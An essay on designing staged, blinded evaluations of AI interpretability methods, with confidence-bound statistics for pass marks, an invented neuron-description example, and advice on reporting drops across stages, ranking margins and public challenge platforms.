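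One objection to preregistration is that AI experiments cost so little that researchers can run them first and register them afterwards. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. Disclosure depends on researchers' honesty, and they face little outside pressure because, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues do not require preregistration.

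Fixed pass marks do not help much if the developers have tuned their method to the targets. Developers need practice targets, but they should not see the targets used to score the method. In AllotNet, Nowak both wrote the planted preferences and designed the model. It is safer for someone else to choose the hidden targets.

Developers learn something about hidden targets from each result they receive on them, so it makes sense to save those targets until the method has passed the earlier tests. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) stopped before a planned blinded stage because it had not passed an earlier screen.

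### How many targets a stage needs

If a method has a failure rate of p, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent targets is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives the upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a method passes tests on 54 synthetic modules, the number in the SASC study, without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 5.4%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 targets without a failure. Singh and colleagues reported 88% accuracy in the default condition, or about 48 of 54 modules, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 21% at the same confidence level.

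The formula assumes that the targets are independent. If the 54 targets were 27 pairs that always succeed or fail together, a perfect result would only give an upper bound of 10.5% on the failure rate. The formula also applies only to targets like those tested. A method could correctly explain any number of modules with a theme and still fail on every neuron that responds to sentence structure.

A perfect score is usually a bad pass mark. A method that fails on only 2% of targets has about a two-in-three chance of making at least one error on 54 targets. A pass mark of 85 out of 100 is more useful. A method that is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance of reaching it, while one that is right 75% of the time has about a 1% chance. If a tester is deciding between those two rates, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the higher one by more than 80.

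### An illustration: describing neurons in words

The method, the targets and all the results in this example are invented. The method returns a short description of what a neuron responds to, or reports that it found no theme. Its developers want to use it on one particular language model. They claim that more than 75% of its descriptions of middle-layer neurons correctly identify which ordinary passages activate the neuron.

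| Stage | 100 targets | What is new | 50 negative controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Synthetic | Programs that respond to a theme, such as days of the week | – | Programs that respond to 200 random words |
| 2. Semi-synthetic | Small networks trained to imitate those programs | The response is learned, so it is inexact | Networks trained on the random words |
| 3. Planted | Neurons in the language model, trained to respond to the same themes | The neuron is part of a large model | Neurons trained on the random words |
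| 4. Natural | Untouched neurons that the method has described | Nobody chose what they respond to | Natural neurons with their activity values shuffled between passages |

A separate team chooses the themes and gives the developers 30 practice targets for each known stage. In stage 3, the team uses two training procedures and matches how strongly the neurons respond, because the way researchers plant something can affect how easy it is to read.

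The score is the correlation between a neuron's activity on a passage and a language model's rating of how well that passage fits the description. If a neuron activates on one passage in a thousand, a random sample of 20,000 contains only about 20 that activate it. Samples of that size for 100 neurons would require two million ratings. The team instead has the model rate 1,000 passages per neuron: some that activate it, some that a search tool finds for the description, and some random ones. It then weights each group by its share of ordinary text. Without the weights, the score would have the same flaw as scores based on top-activating and random passages.

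In stages 1 to 3, graders who know the themes must judge at least 85 of the 100 descriptions correct, and an answer of "no theme" counts as an error. In stage 4, at least 85 of the 100 descriptions must reach a correlation of 0.5. At every stage, the method may report a theme for at most five of the 50 controls. A method with a false-alarm rate of 5% would meet this limit 96% of the time, while a method with a rate of 20% would meet it only 5% of the time.

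The team chose 0.5 because, on the practice targets, this cut-off accepted 95% of correct descriptions and 5% of wrong ones. The wrong ones included near misses, such as "sport" for a neuron that responds only to football, because a score that rejects only absurd descriptions would be too lenient. The team checks these rates again on the hidden targets. If the rates also hold for natural neurons and 85 out of 100 descriptions are accepted, then about (0.85 − 0.05)/0.90 = 89% of the 100 are correct.

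The team runs all four stages even after a failure, which gives 16 possible patterns.

| Result | Most likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Fails every stage | The method or the scoring is broken | Score the known correct descriptions |
| Passes only stage 1 | The method needs clean, exact responses | Add noise to the programs in small steps |
| Passes stages 1 and 2 | Other activity in the large model confuses it | Plant the same themes in a smaller model |
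| Passes stages 1 to 3 | Natural neurons differ from planted ones, or have no short description | Try other methods on the same neurons |
| Passes every stage | The claim has support for neurons that the method chooses to describe | Report how many neurons it declined to describe |
| Fails a stage but passes a later one (11 patterns) | The failed stage is faulty, or harder than intended | Examine that stage before trusting the later pass |

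If the method fails only the limit for controls, it can find real themes but also reports ones that aren't there. Users could still treat its descriptions as suggestions to check, but not as findings.

### Reading mixed results

An early failure is usually strong evidence against a method, but testers should first rule out a fault in the target, such as the small gradients in InterpBench's models. They can check by giving a simple method the correct labels. If the simple method succeeds, as classifiers given labels did on synthetic autoencoder features, the target contains the information and the tested method missed it.

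When a method fails only on natural targets, the targets may not have the kind of explanation it is designed to find. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied the same description method and scoring to several language models. The descriptions predicted the activity of an ordinary model's neurons with an accuracy of 0.565, where guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy was 0.866 for a model designed so that few neurons are active at once. Since the method could describe some neurons, the ordinary model's score is probably low because it has neurons with no short description. Whatever the cause, the method still fails for someone who needs to understand the ordinary model.

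Two methods can also pass every stage where the correct answer is known and then disagree about a natural neuron. If one returns "football" and the other "sport", testers should look for passages where the two descriptions predict different responses, such as a report on a tennis match. If the neuron responds to tennis, "football" is too narrow. If each description correctly predicts some responses that the other misses, the neuron may respond to several things. If no available passage distinguishes the descriptions, testers should report both, because choosing the description from the method with the better record would hide the uncertainty.

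### Report the drops and the rankings

An average over stages can hide the result that matters most. Suppose method A gets 98, 96, 94 and 60 of 100 targets right at four stages, and method B gets 90, 88, 86 and 84. Both average 87, but B is much better at the last stage. A drops 34 points between the last two stages, with a margin of error of about 11. B drops 2 points, with a margin of about 10, so its true drop could be zero or as much as 12 points. Using the same themes at several stages usually narrows these margins, because some themes are harder than others at every stage.

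SASC, for example, was right 74% of the time with its scoring step and 58% without it, averaged over the three conditions. But when Singh and colleagues restricted the text, both versions lost about 21 points, so the average alone overstates how robust scoring makes the method. The scoring step can only choose among the proposed explanations, and it can't help when the restricted text keeps the right one from being proposed.

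*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) similarly argues that an overall score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark for language models, may be good enough to rank models by general safety but can't support a claim about one component of safety. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the result for every test item, which would also let readers of a staged test recalculate the drops for the kinds of target they care about.

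Rankings need a margin of error too. Chanin ran each common autoencoder test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. Two single scores have to differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation of the five scores to be significantly different at the 95% level. This threshold was 0.016 for automated descriptions and 0.086 for spurious correlation removal with 500 deleted entries, so a lead of 0.05 on the second test would not be significant.

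Retraining can also change which method comes first. Chanin trained each of the four similar Matryoshka autoencoders three times, and on several tests each round had a different winner. Researchers who trained each variant only once would have reported a winner on those tests largely by chance. Testers can retrain the models, resample the targets, and report how often each method comes first.

### Blind grading, public platforms and cost

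People who grade explanations should not know which method produced them. Testers can also mix in deliberately wrong explanations and measure how lenient the graders are by the share they accept. These precautions matter most for verbal descriptions, because a grader who hopes that a method works can find a way to match "social gatherings" with "birthdays".

A public challenge platform can test explanation methods independently of their developers. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype for feature attribution. Developers upload their code, and the platform runs it on test data they have not seen, compares the heat maps with hidden correct answers and publishes the scores. The planned tasks range from simple blobs and block shapes to brain scans of healthy adults with artificial lesions added. However, developers can download the platform's trained networks, so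 they could still tune a method to those networks. Training new networks for the final test would prevent this.

Mueller and colleagues also keep a private test set for their circuit benchmark, whose IOI examples use names and objects absent from the public data. But hidden data can't catch every problem. In the competition based on this benchmark, one of the best entries for locating concepts used a flexible network to transform the activations. Arad and colleagues warn that such a network might learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the model. Running the entry on a model with random weights would help show which it did.

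Only four teams took part, submitting ten methods, and many combinations of model and task had no result. Arad and colleagues suggest that limits on memory, running time or access to hardware may explain the gaps. If a platform's most realistic stage also requires the most resources, that stage may get the fewest results, even though results are most needed there. Early stages that require few resources can rule out weak methods before anyone plants behaviours in a large model.

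Developers can tune their methods to any published benchmark. Repeated work on the same tasks can produce methods that fit only those tasks, so Mueller and colleagues included two that interpretability researchers had not studied much. If a method uses a language model, that model may already have been exposed to the published answers, as Claude had been for the IOI circuit. Organisers can generate new targets for each round, but developers may still learn the patterns of the program that generates them. Organisers therefore need to periodically change how they build the targets and rescore older methods on the new ones so that results stay comparable.
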